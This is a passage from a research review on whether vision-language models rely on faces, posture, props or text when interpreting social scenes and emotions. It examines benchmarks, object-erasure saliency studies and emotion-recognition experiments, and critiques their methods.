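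Benova and colleagues applied MM-SHAP to BLIP, BLIP2 and FLAVA on 50 samples. BLIP relied mostly on the text, which received 73% to 89% of the credit, while FLAVA relied almost equally on text and image. For false social captions, the verb's average value in BLIP was 0.30 when the model wrongly accepted the caption and −0.03 when it correctly rejected it. BLIP2 showed the same pattern, with values of 0.13 and −0.01. In FLAVA, the verb pushed towards a match in both cases, with values of 0.15 and 0.14. The researchers conclude that the verb influenced BLIP's mistakes but not its correct rejections.

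That conclusion is too strong. The values for all the pieces add up to the model's output minus its output with everything hidden, so they tend to be higher when the model accepts a caption than when it rejects one, regardless of whether it understands the scene. An average near zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel out. The verb still received 36% of the text's credit in BLIP's correct rejections, so it probably raised the probability for some pairs and lowered it for others. FLAVA's value for correct rejections may be based on very few cases, since at its usual rate it would reject only about six captions in 50. The clearest result is that "begs" made FLAVA more likely to accept the caption for a photograph of someone who was not begging.

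The researchers left LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4o out of this analysis because these models write an answer instead of computing a matching probability. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4o, but LLaVA-NeXT is open, and its token probabilities can be used in place of a matching probability. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) used token probabilities to extend MM-SHAP to four generative models, including two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. For answers with several tokens, they calculated the contributions to each token, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

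In these four models, the text received between 85% and 97% of the credit for answers to ordinary questions about pictures. The models may still have used the pictures substantially, because hiding half of a question can ruin the answer even if the model reads the picture perfectly, and the words then get a lot of credit. A high text share is a reason to check whether the answer changes when the picture does, which CV-Probes makes possible.

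### What else differs between the photographs?

Only one of the two women with cups is begging, but Benova and colleagues say that their clothes, posture and type of cup also differ. They treat these differences as clues from which a viewer can infer intention, though only posture is a social cue. A model could pass by learning that worn clothes and a paper cup go with the word "begs", without inferring what the woman wants from the people walking past. Some other verbs have the same weakness, since a model could link "hunt" to a rifle and "vote" to a ballot box.

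This weakness makes a model's success harder to interpret than its failure. FLAVA failed even though the photographs offered several clues, so it did not use them well. GPT-4o may have succeeded by using the woman's posture, her clothes or both. People may also have relied on her clothes, so matching their score does not show which clues GPT-4o used. A better test would use staged or edited photographs to pair each set of clothes and cup with each activity, giving four kinds of picture, as in the cake example.

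Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, built this kind of balance into a simpler test. They generated 192 images in which a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt take part in one of 12 actions, such as pushing, feeding or hugging. For each action they varied which person was acting and on which side, so models could not infer the answer from colour or position. Eight recent open models correctly identified the person performing the action in 92% to 100% of the images. The main exception was chasing, where InternVL3.5-8B was right only 6% of the time, probably because a still image does not show clearly who is chasing whom. So current models can tell apart scenes in which the same people swap roles, at least when their bodies show who is doing what. Begging is harder to separate from sitting because the difference depends partly on what the person intends.

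Abtahi and Maksud also asked about the image and the sentence separately before asking whether they matched, which CV-Probes does not do. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the person acting in 99% of the images and in all the Japanese sentences that named that person first, but was right only 63% of the time about whether the two matched. LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted almost every sentence, much as FLAVA did. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was right nearly every time. A wrong answer to a matching question is therefore weak evidence that a model missed the visual cue, because it may have made the error when comparing the image with the sentence.

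One way to avoid a model's bias towards answering yes or no is to show it a true and a false caption together and ask which is true. Parcalabescu and Frank did this with VALSE, a test that makes a true caption false by changing a few words. BakLLaVA rejected every caption when given one at a time, but chose the true one 83% of the time when given both.

However, a model that sees both captions can sometimes pick the true one without the picture. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks of this general kind and found that many false captions were longer or less plausible than the true ones. In one benchmark, for example, the false caption for a boy playing in a park described a park playing in a boy. On another, SugarCrepe, a model that received only the captions scored 82%, compared with 73% for a version of CLIP that also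 saw the pictures.

In CV-Probes, the same social caption is true of one photograph and false of another, so a model that read only the caption would accept it equally often for both. But Benova and colleagues score each image-caption pair separately, so their results don't show whether a model ever got both photographs in a set right. Udandarao and colleagues recommend giving credit only if a model matches a whole group of images and captions correctly.

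### Indirect remarks and sarcasm

The meaning of an ambiguous remark can also depend on what a picture shows. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 1,677 images from films and first-person videos with an indirect request to someone in the scene. The model chooses which of four options describes what the speaker wants. In one item about a badly parked car, one option is that the speaker is inviting the listener to play a spot-the-difference puzzle, presumably because the remark used those words as a joke.

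Each wrong option represents a different mistake. The superficial option is a literal reading of the remark. Another would make sense in a different scene. The third resembles the right answer but mentions an object that is missing from the scene, though one would expect to see it there. GPT-4o generated the remarks and options, and human raters filtered them.

On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 94%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 72% and GPT-4o 62%. Most models chose the superficial option more often than any other wrong one. Nam and colleagues conclude that models confuse a speaker's intention with "superficial correlations in the visual scene", but choices of this option can't show that, because GPT-4o wrote it from the literal wording of the remark. The wrong option that comes closest to testing visual shortcuts is the one based on an object that is expected in the scene but absent. It accounted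 for 27 of GPT-4o's 151 errors and 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 111. Relying on what usually appears in a scene was therefore a minor source of error in these models, which all date from 2024 and early 2025.

Sarcasm raises a related problem, because models must distinguish a caption that deliberately conflicts with its picture from one that belongs to a different picture. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) paired each of 1,000 images with a sarcastic caption, a literal one and one taken from a similar image. It asked four models, again from 2024 and early 2025, whether each caption was sarcastic. Three of them correctly said no to at least 96% of the mismatched captions, but recognised only 8% to 14% of the sarcastic ones. This is the reverse of FLAVA's pattern and just as uninformative, because the models said no to most captions of both kinds. When a model had to get both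 the sarcastic and the mismatched caption for an image right, these three scored 7% to 13%, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 71.5% for people.

These scores are weak evidence of how the models used the pictures. A classifier given only the captions classified 99.6% of them correctly, because people had written the sarcastic ones on social media and a model had written the rest. Removing the images raised the share of images for which InternVL2.5-8B got both captions right from 7% to 47%.

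A better-controlled experiment added sarcasm markers to the accidental mismatches without changing anything else. Some captions gained "lol" or a hashtag, and others gained words presented as text found in the image. LLaVA-1.6-7B correctly judged 86% of the original captions not to be sarcastic, but only 9% after the supposed image text was added. It evidently responded to the marker without checking whether the caption and picture together made a joke. The cue here is textual, but the error is similar to reporting a celebration because a cake is visible. A person might also take "lol" as a sign that the writer was joking, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable.

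## Do models and people rely on the same parts of a scene?

GPT-4o could tell begging from sitting almost as well as people could, but its score did not show whether it had used the woman's posture, her clothes or both. Researchers can test which parts of a picture matter by erasing them one at a time and seeing how the description changes. They can run the same test on people, but comparing the results needs care because people and models can often guess the erased part from what remains.

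### Removing one object at a time

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, developed this method to study people. In their example, a photograph shows someone changing the batteries in a TV remote control, with sunglasses and a sheet of blue paper nearby. Erasing the remote control changes how people describe the picture a great deal, while erasing the sunglasses or the blue paper hardly changes it, even though the blue paper stands out most.

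In 28 of the 36 photographs staged for the study, a person or a person's hands mattered most. In another experiment, participants saw each photograph for half a second while keeping their eyes on one object. They described the scene more accurately when that object was one whose removal had changed other people's descriptions, so the method seems to identify things that people need to see.

In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) automated most of the procedure and applied it to VLMs, calling the result Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS). GPT-4o first lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out backgrounds such as sky and walls. A segmentation program outlines each object, merges neighbouring objects of the same kind, and drops any that cover more than 30% of the picture. An image generator, Nano Banana 2, then erases one object and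 fills the gap with plausible background (inpainting).

The model under test is instructed to describe the original and each edited copy in one sentence, giving its best guess about what is happening and leaving out objects that don't help explain the scene. It describes each picture five times because its wording varies between attempts.

A separate program converts every description into a vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The score of an object o is one minus the average similarity between the descriptions from before and after its removal:

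CSS(o) = 1 − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ cos( E(dⱼ), E(d′ₖ) )

Here d₁ to d_N are the descriptions of the original, d′₁ to d′_N are those of the edited copy, and E maps a description to its vector. With N = 5, the average covers 25 pairs.

In an invented example with N = 2, a photograph shows a man shouting at a woman beside a birthday cake. Erasing the cake gives similarities of 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89 for the four pairs of descriptions. These average 0.90, so the cake scores 0.10. Erasing the man instead gives 0.63, 0.57, 0.62 and 0.58, which average 0.60, so he scores 0.40. The description depends more on the man than on the cake. It may not depend on the cake at all, since two descriptions of the unedited photograph could easily differ by 0.10. The scores are therefore best for ranking objects within one scene.

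Embeddings seem to be an acceptable substitute for human judgement here. In the 2025 study, similarity scores from two language models correlated with human ratings at 0.70 and 0.72, compared with 0.75 between human raters. Wen and colleagues used a different embedding model, but replacing it with either of two others barely changed the ranking of the erased objects.

### How often do models and people agree?

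The test used 307 photographs of everyday scenes and 1,306 edited copies, each with one object missing. Fourteen annotators checked that the objects were gone. The researchers then asked 227 people to describe the pictures, giving them the same instruction as the models. About ten people described each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. The 19 models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and smaller open models.

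The object that mattered most to a model also mattered most to people in 57% to 65% of scenes, depending on the model. Two groups of five people agreed on the top object in 73% of scenes, and an object chosen at random would match people's top object in about 25%. Wen and colleagues also compared the full rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The models scored between 0.37 and 0.51, and people scored 0.58.

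The figures for people may be slightly too high. Only about ten people described each original photograph, and the scoring used all of them for one group, so the other group must have included at least some of the same people. That overlap would make the two groups' scores more alike. Each model's scores came only from its own descriptions.

Agreement also depended heavily on how clear the scene was. The researchers sorted the scenes into four levels of clarity by estimating how consistently individual people's descriptions pointed to the same object. The table shows the percentage of scenes at each level in which the average model, or a second group of people, had the same most important object as the first group of people.

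| Consistency among people | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| Second quarter | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| Third quarter | 73.5 | 98.7 |
| Highest quarter | 91.8 | 100.0 |

The near-perfect human scores in the lower half of the table partly reflect the sorting, because the researchers selected those scenes for agreement among the same people. The models' scores aren't inflated in this way. When people strongly agreed on the most important object, the average model chose it 92% of the time. The gap between people and models was widest in the third quarter, where most people agreed but models missed the object in about 25% of the scenes.

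*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026) turns the same procedure into AUTO-SUM, a tool that predicts which objects matter to people. AUTO-SUM chose the right object in 63% of scenes with GPT-5.4 and in 58% with the open model Ovis2. These results are based on the same photographs and human descriptions as the CSS findings, so they do not independently confirm them.

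DeepGaze, which learned from records of where people look, chose the object most important to people in 46% of scenes, and a program that detects visual contrast did so in 39%. Neither program describes the scene. So although GPT-5.4 differs from people, the objects it relies on match theirs much more closely than the most eye-catching objects do.

### Size, position and the presence of people

To explain the differences, Wen and colleagues recorded four properties of each erased object: its area, its distance from the centre, whether it was a person, and its low-level saliency, meaning how much it stood out in brightness, colour and edge direction. They correlated each property with the CSS scores. Compared with people, models were more sensitive to size, centrality and low-level saliency, and less sensitive to whether the object was a person. The researchers suspect that the bias towards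 large, central objects comes from training pictures that put the main subject in the middle.

The differences remained when the researchers erased objects with another inpainting program. They mostly remained with other embedding models too, although with one of them, fewer vision-language models differed clearly from people in low-level saliency. The researchers also checked whether erasing larger objects changed more of the surrounding picture. They found only a weak link between these changes and object size (r = −0.17), and the changes affected models and people about equally.

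However, the researchers tested each property separately, and large objects in photographs are often also central and eye-catching. The models' higher sensitivity to size, centrality and saliency may therefore be a single tendency measured in three ways. Greater variety in people's descriptions could also weaken their correlations, but it would do so for all four properties, so it can't explain why people were more sensitive than models to removing a person.

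The researchers next asked whether the models that differed most from people in one of these sensitivities also agreed with them least about the most important object:

| Difference from people in sensitivity to | Correlation with agreement | p |
|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.613 | 0.021 |
| Low-level saliency | −0.375 | 0.127 |
| Centrality | −0.230 | 0.264 |
| Person or not | −0.153 | 0.340 |

Models with more excess sensitivity to size tended to agree with people less often. Wen and colleagues conclude that size is the dominant cause of the disagreement, but a correlation across 19 models from six families is weak evidence for this. If size had no bearing on the result, the chance of a correlation at least this strong in the predicted direction would be 0.021. Because the study tested four properties, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, which this result does not meet.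 The p-value of 0.34 for people neither supports nor rules out the idea that lower sensitivity to people explains the disagreement.

One photograph shows why the effect of an object's size is hard to separate from other explanations. In a scene with a white bird and some fishing gear, the fishing rod was the most important object to people, but all 19 models missed it. The researchers attribute this to the bird, which takes up much more of the picture. They also report that people who saw the copy without the rod described the gear as rubbish, while models often worked out that it was for fishing or even described the rod as still there. If a model can infer the rod, the rod will get a low score whatever its size. Small objects may be easier to infer because erasing them leaves more of the scene intact, so some of the models' apparent sensitivity to size could instead reflect how easily they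 can guess what was erased.

### People who are no longer in the picture

The lower sensitivity to people has two possible explanations, which Wen and colleagues could not tell apart. Models might mention people less often than human observers do, or they might keep mentioning people who have been erased from the scene. In either case, removing a person would change the description less.

Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *NOBODY Was There*, investigated this with the same photographs. They used the 664 pictures with nobody in them, of which 562 had never contained a person and 102 had been edited to remove their only person. Across 22 open models, some newer than those in the CSS study, 48.8% of captions mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of human captions. When people were visible, models mentioned them about as often as human observers did, so the models' error was adding people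 who were absent.

A training experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the models further on pairs of captions. In most pairs, the preferred caption was the one that did not mention an absent person. In the 14 models that had not been used to create the training data, the share of captions mentioning absent people fell from 46.4% to 10.4%. All 22 models became more sensitive to the removal of a person.

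The models were much more likely to add people to scenes with things that people use, such as tableware and tools, than to scenes with animals or plants. Human captions showed no such pattern. The models' captions usually presented the objects as part of someone's activity, much as a snow-covered mountain led older video models to report a skier. Tableware shows that people eat there, but not that anyone is eating now, so the models were relying on it as a spurious cue.

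The effect was far weaker on 400 other photographs without people, where only about 13% of the models' captions mentioned a person before the training. The instruction to guess what might be happening also makes it more likely that a model or participant will imagine someone, although the human participants had the same instruction.

Readers seem to consider it a fault when a caption mentions people who aren't in the scene. Human judges chose between a model's caption and a typical human one. Their odds of choosing the model's caption were about a third as high when only that caption mentioned an absent person as when neither did.

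### Attention maps and eye movements

Attention maps would be a much easier way to find out which objects matter, since they require no editing. Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of map on one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The first used the raw attention weights. The second, Grad-CAM, estimates how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the model's internal signals for each region. The third combined the two. For each object, the researchers took the highest value the map reached inside the object's outline for any word of the description.

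All three maps correlated negatively with the CSS rankings, with an average Kendall's τ of −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for the combined method. The maps therefore tended to rank the important objects below the unimportant ones. The researchers do not fully explain this. Attention need not show what an answer depends on, but that alone would produce scores near zero, not negative ones. They note that the maps often highlighted irrelevant areas. Scoring each object by its highest value may have made this worse, because a single bright spot is enough to push an object to the top. The researchers tested only one model, so it is unclear how general the result is.

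Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, compared models' attention maps with people's eye movements. They showed 49 students 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. Some students described the scene, and others said what someone in it was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four small captioning models on both tasks. The models' maps matched the students' eye movements 47% to 89% as well as one student's eye movements matched another's.

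The attention maps that best matched the students' gaze were almost uniform, covering about 195 of the 196 image patches, while the students' gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The measure compares the ranking of locations in the map with the ranking in the person's gaze, so it barely penalises a lack of focus. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that diffuse maps may score well because they cover places that people glance at while exploring. A good match with human gaze is therefore poor evidence that a model has picked out the same gesture or face.

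Removing objects gives a more informative comparison with eye movements. Wen, Skaza and colleagues used recordings of 6,720 museum visitors looking at 40 photographs. The visitors looked at the objects that most affected GPT-5.4's output for about as long as they looked at those selected by DeepGaze, even though AUTO-SUM was not trained on eye movements.

The researchers also used the 36 photographs from the 2025 study, which form 18 minimal pairs that differ in an object or a person's posture. DeepGaze produced nearly identical maps for both pictures in a pair, with a median correlation of 0.95. People's eye movements differed much more, with a correlation of 0.25, and the maps from GPT-5.4 fell in between at 0.50. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to rely on different parts of the scene when the meaning changes, though the shift is smaller than in people's gaze. Some of this shift may be noise, since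 random variation in the model's wording would also make the maps differ.

### Accurate descriptions of social scenes

The CSS study used photographs of all kinds of everyday scenes, while *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) focuses on social ones. Its Complex Social Behavior dataset contains 100 film frames, which research assistants chose because understanding them requires reasoning about social interactions or complex behaviour. For comparison, the study adds 100 pictures from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of photographs in which people are often absent or doing something simple.

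Twenty people described each picture, and another 50 voted for the best description, which became the standard. The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar this standard was to descriptions from nine models and to the four best and four worst of the remaining human descriptions. Four of the models were captioning systems from 2017 to 2022, and the other five were later general-purpose models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

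On the film frames, the older systems scored below even the worst human descriptions. All five newer models scored close to the best human descriptions and did about as well as they did on the ordinary photographs. The films might have been in their training data, but the models did similarly well on 100 pictures that the researchers had never posted online.

A model can describe an event correctly but say little about the feelings involved. In one frame, a boy laughs and yelps with pain as a chuckling nurse vaccinates him. A system from 2017 described only a boy in a baseball hat and a man. A model from 2024 recognised the injection but wrote that the boy "appears to be reacting energetically to the shot", which leaves out the pain and the laughter. A model can't be this vague when it has to answer a direct question instead of writing a free description, which may help explain why models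 did so much worse on SIV-Bench's questions about emotions and intentions.

Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the errors into five types. For descriptions with each type of error, the table shows the average similarity to the standard across all nine models and both sets of pictures.

| Error | What the model did | Similarity to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 |
| Spatial dependence | Relied on different regions from people | 0.56 |
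| Scene understanding | Recognised a relevant object but left it out | 0.47 |
| Recognition | Misidentified an object | 0.41 |
| Detection | Failed to notice a relevant object | 0.41 |
| Hallucination | Mentioned an object that was not there | 0.38 |

These types mostly concern objects, so they only partly match the categories of missing, wrong and misread cues. A detection error is a missed cue, but no type covers a model that detects an open mouth and labels laughter as anger. The newer models still made some spatial dependence errors, though these became less common over the years on the film frames. They made very few errors of any other type.

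To find spatial dependence errors, the researchers covered about a third of each picture with a black mask, in three different positions, and had people and models describe each masked version. They measured how much of the original description remained under each mask, which gave three numbers for people and three for each model. They counted an error if the correlation between a model's numbers and people's was more than two standard deviations below the usual correlation between people.

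A correlation based on three numbers is very unstable. Suppose people's descriptions under the three masks have similarities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 to the original, and a model's have 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89. The correlation is −0.5, which could count as an error, although the model's descriptions hardly changed. A model that can fill in whatever the mask hides may therefore appear to rely on the wrong region. This noise might also explain why the error rate on the MS-COCO pictures was about the same for all nine models, even though the newer ones described the pictures better.

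The masks can themselves cause errors. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that image classifiers may respond to the pattern of a mask instead of the rest of the picture. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns, were especially prone to this. All four captioning systems used one to process images. Given a masked picture of people fleeing a fire, the 2017 system described a man in a dark room, perhaps because it interpreted the black mask as darkness. Some of the improvement on the film frames may therefore reflect a greater tolerance of masks.

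Descriptions with spatial dependence errors had lower similarity (0.56 compared with 0.71). But the older systems made more of these errors and also wrote worse descriptions in general, so the difference does not show that relying on a different region made the descriptions worse.

### Is a different region a wrong one?

When someone mimes a basketball shot in a living room, the room is a misleading cue because it suggests a different activity. CSS and the masking test compare a model's answers with people's rather than with a correct answer, so they can show that models and people rely on different things but not that the model is mistaken. In the fishing example, the models that still described fishing after the rod was removed were right about the original scene, and they arguably made better use of the remaining gear than the people who saw rubbish.

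A model is clearly mistaken if it reports an erased object as visible. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in *MissingBench-Verified*, using 118 pictures of objects that lacked an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The share of correct answers ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although every model had recognised the part in at least 93% of the unedited pictures. The test is small, contains no social scenes, and uses highly unusual objects. Still, CSS could add a similar question about whether the erased object is visible, which would help to separate a sensible inference from a false report.

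Erasing an object sometimes leaves part of it visible. *BEAF* (2024), an earlier test that also erased objects, points out that a remnant such as a cat's tail can show both people and machines that a cat was there. A model that still mentions the cat may then be reading the picture well.

Erasing one object at a time can also hide a model's reliance on props. Wen, Skaza and colleagues give the example of a birthday party with a cake, candles and party hats. Without the cake, the candles and hats still indicate a birthday, so the model's description changes little and the cake gets a low score. The same is true of the candles and the hats, so every prop could get a low score even if the model recognised celebrations entirely by their props.

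They suggest erasing related objects together. Erasing objects in every combination and averaging the effects would be more thorough, as in the Shapley values used to measure the influence of the word "begs". But a scene with six objects has 64 combinations, counting the original, and each would need its own group of people to describe it.

Erasing an object can also make it look more important than it is. In a scene where two people fight beside a table with bottles on it, erasing only the table leaves the bottles floating in the air, and a description may mention this. The table then gets a high score although it has nothing to do with the fight. The annotators checked whether each object was gone, but not whether the scene was still physically possible.

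The method's main limitation for social scenes is that it removes whole people. Removing the shouting man also removes his face, raised arm and gaze direction, so the score cannot show which of them mattered. The score would be high for a model that recognized the quarrel, but it could be equally high for one that only detected two people standing close together. To find out whether a model uses the man's expression, the tester has to leave him in the picture and change only his face or his surroundings.

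## Do models judge emotion from expressions or from surrounding objects?

Psychologists have long studied how people judge emotion. They change either a face or its surroundings, keep the other the same, and have found that people read the same face differently when the body or the setting changes.

### The same face in different scenes

In 2008, Hillel Aviezer and colleagues placed disgusted faces on the bodies of actors in scenes expressing disgust, anger, fear or sadness. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, participants labelled the disgusted face as angry on 80% of trials in the angry scene. In a second experiment, a disgusted face appeared either on a man holding soiled underwear or on a bodybuilder showing off his torso. Participants judged 80% of the expressions to be negative on the man with the underwear and none on the bodybuilder.

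These pictures changed posture and objects together, so they don't show how much the underwear mattered. *Asymmetries of Influence* describes a later experiment that changed only posture and did not reproduce Aviezer's pattern of results. The paper lists the missing props, the choice of faces and the 600-millisecond viewing time as possible reasons.

Context has more influence when the face is hard to read. The review *Faces in Context* describes an experiment with faces blended between happy and fearful, in which the body affected judgements most when the face was most ambiguous. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) reports a similar result with 100 short videos of people playing a game for lottery tickets. Each player had just learned whether the other had shared the tickets or tried to steal them. Some raters saw only the player's face, some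 read only a description of the game and its outcome, and some had both. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% of the judgements made with both were closer to the face-only judgements than to the outcome-only ones. For the least expressive third, face and outcome had equal influence.

Han and Gratch start from a standard account of how people combine the two sources, called Bayesian cue integration:

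P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f) × P(e | c) / P(e)

Here e is an emotion, f is the face, c is the context, and P(e) is how common the emotion is in general. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

In an invented example, joy and sadness are the only possible emotions and are equally common. A guest's face alone suggests sadness with a probability of 90%, while the birthday cake beside her alone suggests joy with a probability of 80%. Multiplying the probabilities from the two cues gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for sadness and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for joy, so the probability of sadness is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If her face fitted both emotions equally well, the probability of joy would be 80%, based on the cake alone. It is therefore reasonable to rely on an object when the expression is unclear, but an error to let it outweigh a clear expression.

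To account for expressive faces, Han and Gratch gave the face a weight w between 0.5 and 1:

P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f)ʷ × P(e | c)¹⁻ʷ / P(e)

With w = 0.9, the probability that the guest is sad rises to 86%. The weighted version matched people's judgements better. Its correlation with people's ratings of how positive or negative the players seemed was 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the original.

People sometimes smile when they are distressed, so even a clear expression can be misleading about what they feel. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) proposes a benchmark that labels expressed and inner emotion separately. It points out that conflicting signals can mean that someone is hiding a feeling, but can also come from mixed emotions or a personal style of expression. Tests of whether models rely on props should therefore use questions about what the person's face shows,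 because a model that calls a smiling mourner sad on the basis of a coffin may be right about what the mourner feels.

Objects are also legitimate evidence when the question is about causes. *Why We Feel* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a question about what might have caused a baby's delight, and the listed answers include a Halloween costume and a bib with a pumpkin on it. The question already names the emotion, so it does not test whether the model can recognize that emotion from the baby's face.

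### Covering the face or showing only the face

Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, covered the faces in two collections of everyday photographs, HECO and EMOTIC. Three models chose one of six emotions or "neutral" for the most prominent person in each photograph. Each model was tested with a plain prompt and a longer one that asked how parts of the body expressed the emotion. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the emotions. An emotion's F1 score combines the share of the model's answers for that emotion that are right with the share of that emotion's cases it finds.

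| | Plain prompt, face visible | Plain prompt, face covered | Body prompt, face visible | Body prompt, face covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HECO | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, HECO | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, HECO | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EMOTIC | 28.6 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, EMOTIC | 23.3 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
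| Gemma 3 12B, EMOTIC | 26.5 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.8 |

With the plain prompt, covering the faces lowered every model's score by 6 to 16 points. A model that judged emotion only from surrounding objects would have lost little, so these models probably use faces. Some of the drop may come from the coloured blocks used to cover the faces, since masks can disturb a model's answers.

The body prompt recovered much of the loss, and nearly all of it for Gemini, so the covered photographs still contained useful information that the models did not use with the plain prompt. Saim and colleagues credit the body, but the setting was visible too, and their prompt invited the model to tell a story about the scene. For one photograph of a snowboarder, the model answered "neutral" to the plain prompt and happiness, the correct answer, to the body prompt. Its story mentions legs and a raised hand, but also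 a rush of exhilaration in mid-air, which the model could have inferred from the snowboarding alone.

Models can get some information about emotion from the body alone. On laboratory photographs of people posing an emotion with their faces covered, Gemini scored 51.9 even with the plain prompt. The researchers did not measure what the surroundings contributed in everyday photographs, which would have required covering the people and leaving the rest visible.

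*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models recognise emotion from faces alone. The models were given 11,072 face images and a list of possible emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.6%, compared with 12.5% to 14.3% for guessing. Most models recognised happiness well but almost never recognised contempt.

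GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored only about 23%. Zhang and colleagues say that both models tended to answer "neutral" when a face was blurry. That probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4o scored 12.7% on one of the four image sets, which is no better than guessing. A model that called almost every face neutral would get similar results whether it could not see the expression or was reluctant to label it, so the scores are poor evidence of what either model can see.

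The formula shows why a model that reads faces badly would rely on context. If it calls the sad guest joyful, it may have failed to recognise her sadness and then relied on the cake. It might even have answered "joy" without the cake. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that models tend to replace rare emotions with common ones because their training data contain few examples of them. A test of whether a prop changes the model's answer therefore needs to include the same face without the prop.

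Han and Gratch came closer to separating face and context when they gave GPT-4o-mini four frames from each game video. From the face alone, the model's estimates of how positive or negative the player seemed had a correlation of only 0.20 with ratings from people who had both the face and the context. The correlation rose to 0.58 when the model also had the outcome of the game, and to 0.68 when the prompt included a score for the expressiveness of the face and told the model to weigh the face accordingly. For specific emotions, the three correlations were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.66. Most of the agreement on positive and negative feeling appeared only when the model had the outcome. Han and Gratch do not report results for the outcome alone, so it is unclear how much the face added. The context was also a sentence about the game rather than an object in the picture.

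No published experiment appears to have set a clear expression against a contradictory prop and measured which one a current VLM follows.

Research on people offers a suitable design. In *The influence of body posture on facial expression perception in Autism*, participants judged faces blended between anger and disgust, then bodies blended in the same way, and then the faces on angry or disgusted bodies. A version for models could replace the bodies with props, showing the model the sad guest alone, the cake alone, and the two together. The formula would then predict the model's answer to the combined picture from its answers to the separate ones. If the model chose joy much more often than predicted, it would be giving the cake too much weight. Varying the strength of the expression would show how clear it has to be before the model stops relying on the cake.

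### A smile mistaken for joy

*VIBE* concerns a different failure, in which a model sees the right cue but misreads it. In one clip, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while the woman next to him pats his leg in sympathy. InternVL2 26B correctly reported the smile but took it as a sign of joy. Equating a smile with joy resembles a shortcut, but the smile is part of the man's behaviour rather than a surrounding object, and the evidence against joy is on the same face. A model that relies on a cake needs to pay more attention to the people, but InternVL2 had already noticed the smile and needed to weigh it against the tears.

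The researchers first checked whether video helped models recognise emotions. They used more than 9,000 clips of under four seconds from Chinese and English television series and asked the models what the speaker was feeling. Adding the video to the transcript raised the F1 scores of two Qwen models, from 44.6 to 45.6 and from 44.9 to 47.6. It lowered the scores of two InternVL2 models, from 48.8 to 42.2 and from 49.3 to 46.8.

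The researchers then had InternVL2 26B describe the speaker's face and body in words and passed the description to GPT-4o-mini. Compared with the transcript alone, this raised the score slightly on the English clips (from 49.8 to 50.9) but lowered it on the Chinese ones (from 56.8 to 54.3). A vote among five predictions, some made with the transcript and some without, scored higher, at 52.3 on the English clips and 59.2 on the Chinese ones. They conclude that the descriptions contain information that the transcript lacks. That is plausible, but voting can also raise scores by cancelling out random errors.

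To find out what went wrong, the researchers selected clips for which the predicted emotion was very unlikely to occur with the correct one, such as joy instead of anger. GPT-4o split each description into visible cues, such as a smile, and inferences drawn from them, such as happiness. Two to four people then watched each clip, named the speaker's emotion, marked whether each cue was present, and rated the inferences. They agreed on 74.5% of the cues and 52.8% of the inferences, compared with 50% and 33% expected by chance.

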